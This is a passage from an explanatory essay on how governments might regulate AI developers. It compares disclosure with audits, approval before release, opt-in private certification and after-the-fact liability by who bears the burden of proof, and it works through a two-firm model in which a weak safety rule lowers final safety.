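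A balance-of-harms test would let a regulator block an AI release with a 5% chance of catastrophe, which a more-likely-than-not standard would allow. To apply the test properly, the regulator would also have to weigh large but unlikely benefits, such as the medical advances Bostrom hopes for.

### Four ways to regulate developers

Governments can combine the following designs, but each places the burden of proof differently.

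| Design | Who must prove what | Likely false positives | Likely false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure with audits | The developer shows that it followed its own safety plan; the authority must prove any breach | Penalties for harmless lapses | A developer follows a weak plan and releases a dangerous model |
| Approval before release | The developer shows that its model is safe | Safe models wait because their developers cannot prove they are safe | The tests overlook a danger, or the developer uses the model internally without approval |
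| Opt-in private oversight | The developer satisfies a private body; a victim of misuse must then prove serious misconduct | A careful developer loses its protection because of its certifier's mistakes | A lenient certifier shields a careless developer |
| Liability afterwards | The victim usually proves that the developer was careless and caused the harm | A court blames a rich developer for someone else's misuse | The victim cannot prove the cause, or the developer cannot pay |

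Disclosure with audits, as in Illinois, does the least damage when it is mistaken, and it produces evidence that officials can use for stronger measures. By itself, though, it does not stop a dangerous release.

Approval before release puts the burden on the developer, but the result also depends on what happens if the regulator does nothing. In 1938, after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, the United States began requiring drug companies to submit evidence of safety. If the Food and Drug Administration did not reject a drug within 60 days, the company could sell it, so delay caused false negatives. Since 1962 the agency has had to approve each new drug explicitly, so delay now keeps useful drugs off the market.

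*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a similar system for AI, based mainly on how the US government certifies aircraft. A developer would need permission before training any model above a computing threshold. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the developer would plan an experiment for each. The model could go on sale only after passing them all.

The proposal acknowledges serious problems. A company might use an unapproved model internally, and nobody knows how to write a complete list of requirements or design a reliable experiment for each one. These gaps would cause false negatives. A computing threshold might also cover safe models, and the paperwork could slow innovation, which would add false positives. Approval is easier to justify for a narrow requirement that a regulator can check, such as protecting the model's files against theft, than for safety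 in general.

Ball proposes letting developers choose whether to accept private oversight. The government would license several private bodies, which would set standards and audit their members every year. In return, a certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm its customers cause by misusing its models. The protection would not cover recklessness, deceit or gross negligence.

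Competition could lead private certifiers to lower their standards. To discourage this, the government could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would remove legal protection from every developer it had certified. Ball admits this is a blunt measure. It gives developers a reason to avoid lenient certifiers, but it would also punish a careful developer for the failings of another. Officials might hesitate to use it against a certifier that covered most of the industry.

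Ball also suggests a weaker protection, in which courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but a victim could still win by proving ordinary carelessness. The presumption could apply to every claim or only to the largest harms, such as property damage above $500 million. Weaker protection would reduce false negatives, but fewer developers might seek certification.

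A developer that stayed out of the system would remain liable under existing law. Courts could then judge actual harm instead of predictions, which Ball accepts is an advantage. But he thinks liability is a poor way to deal with customers' misuse of a technology as versatile as AI. Juries award very different sums for similar injuries, and only about half the money reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the US compensation scheme for vaccine injuries. Lawyers also tend to sue whoever has the most money. If someone used Manus, a Chinese product partly built on an Anthropic model, to cause harm, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue.

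Ball compares AI developers to telephone companies, which victims of telephone fraud cannot sue. The comparison is weaker for a developer that has tested a model, found that it can help with a particular kind of attack, and can add a safeguard. Protecting that developer from lawsuits makes sense only if the private body would require the safeguard.

### Weak rules can backfire

A rule can also make AI less safe by changing who pays for safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. In the model, a safer product earns more revenue, the two companies share this revenue, and each further improvement in safety costs more than the last.

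In a simple version of the model, the companies split the revenue equally. Let d be the level of safety that the developer reaches and s the final level after the specialist's work. Their profits are

developer: s/2 − d²

specialist: s/2 − (s − d)²

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, so the final safety level is 0.50 and each earns 0.1875. Suppose the law requires a level of 0.40 from the specialist alone. The developer can then stop spending on safety, because the specialist must meet the requirement by itself. The developer's profit rises to 0.20, the specialist's falls to 0.04, and final safety drops from 0.50 to 0.40.

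In this example, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe. A stronger rule that covers both companies, requiring 0.50 from the developer and 1.00 from the specialist, doubles final safety, and each company earns 0.25. They would not reach this result without the law, because once the developer had invested its share, the specialist could earn more by doing less than it had promised.

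Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the specialist alone will backfire however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. The proof depends on the assumed pattern of costs and on customers paying for safety. The model also assumes that the regulator can measure safety exactly, which is far from possible for frontier AI.

The result applies best to faults that customers notice. If customers will not pay to prevent harm to outsiders, the developer may already spend little on preventing it and so have little to cut. The model is mainly an argument against regulating only the hospitals, banks and other businesses that adapt AI, but the EU's rules for general-purpose models and the laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to developers.
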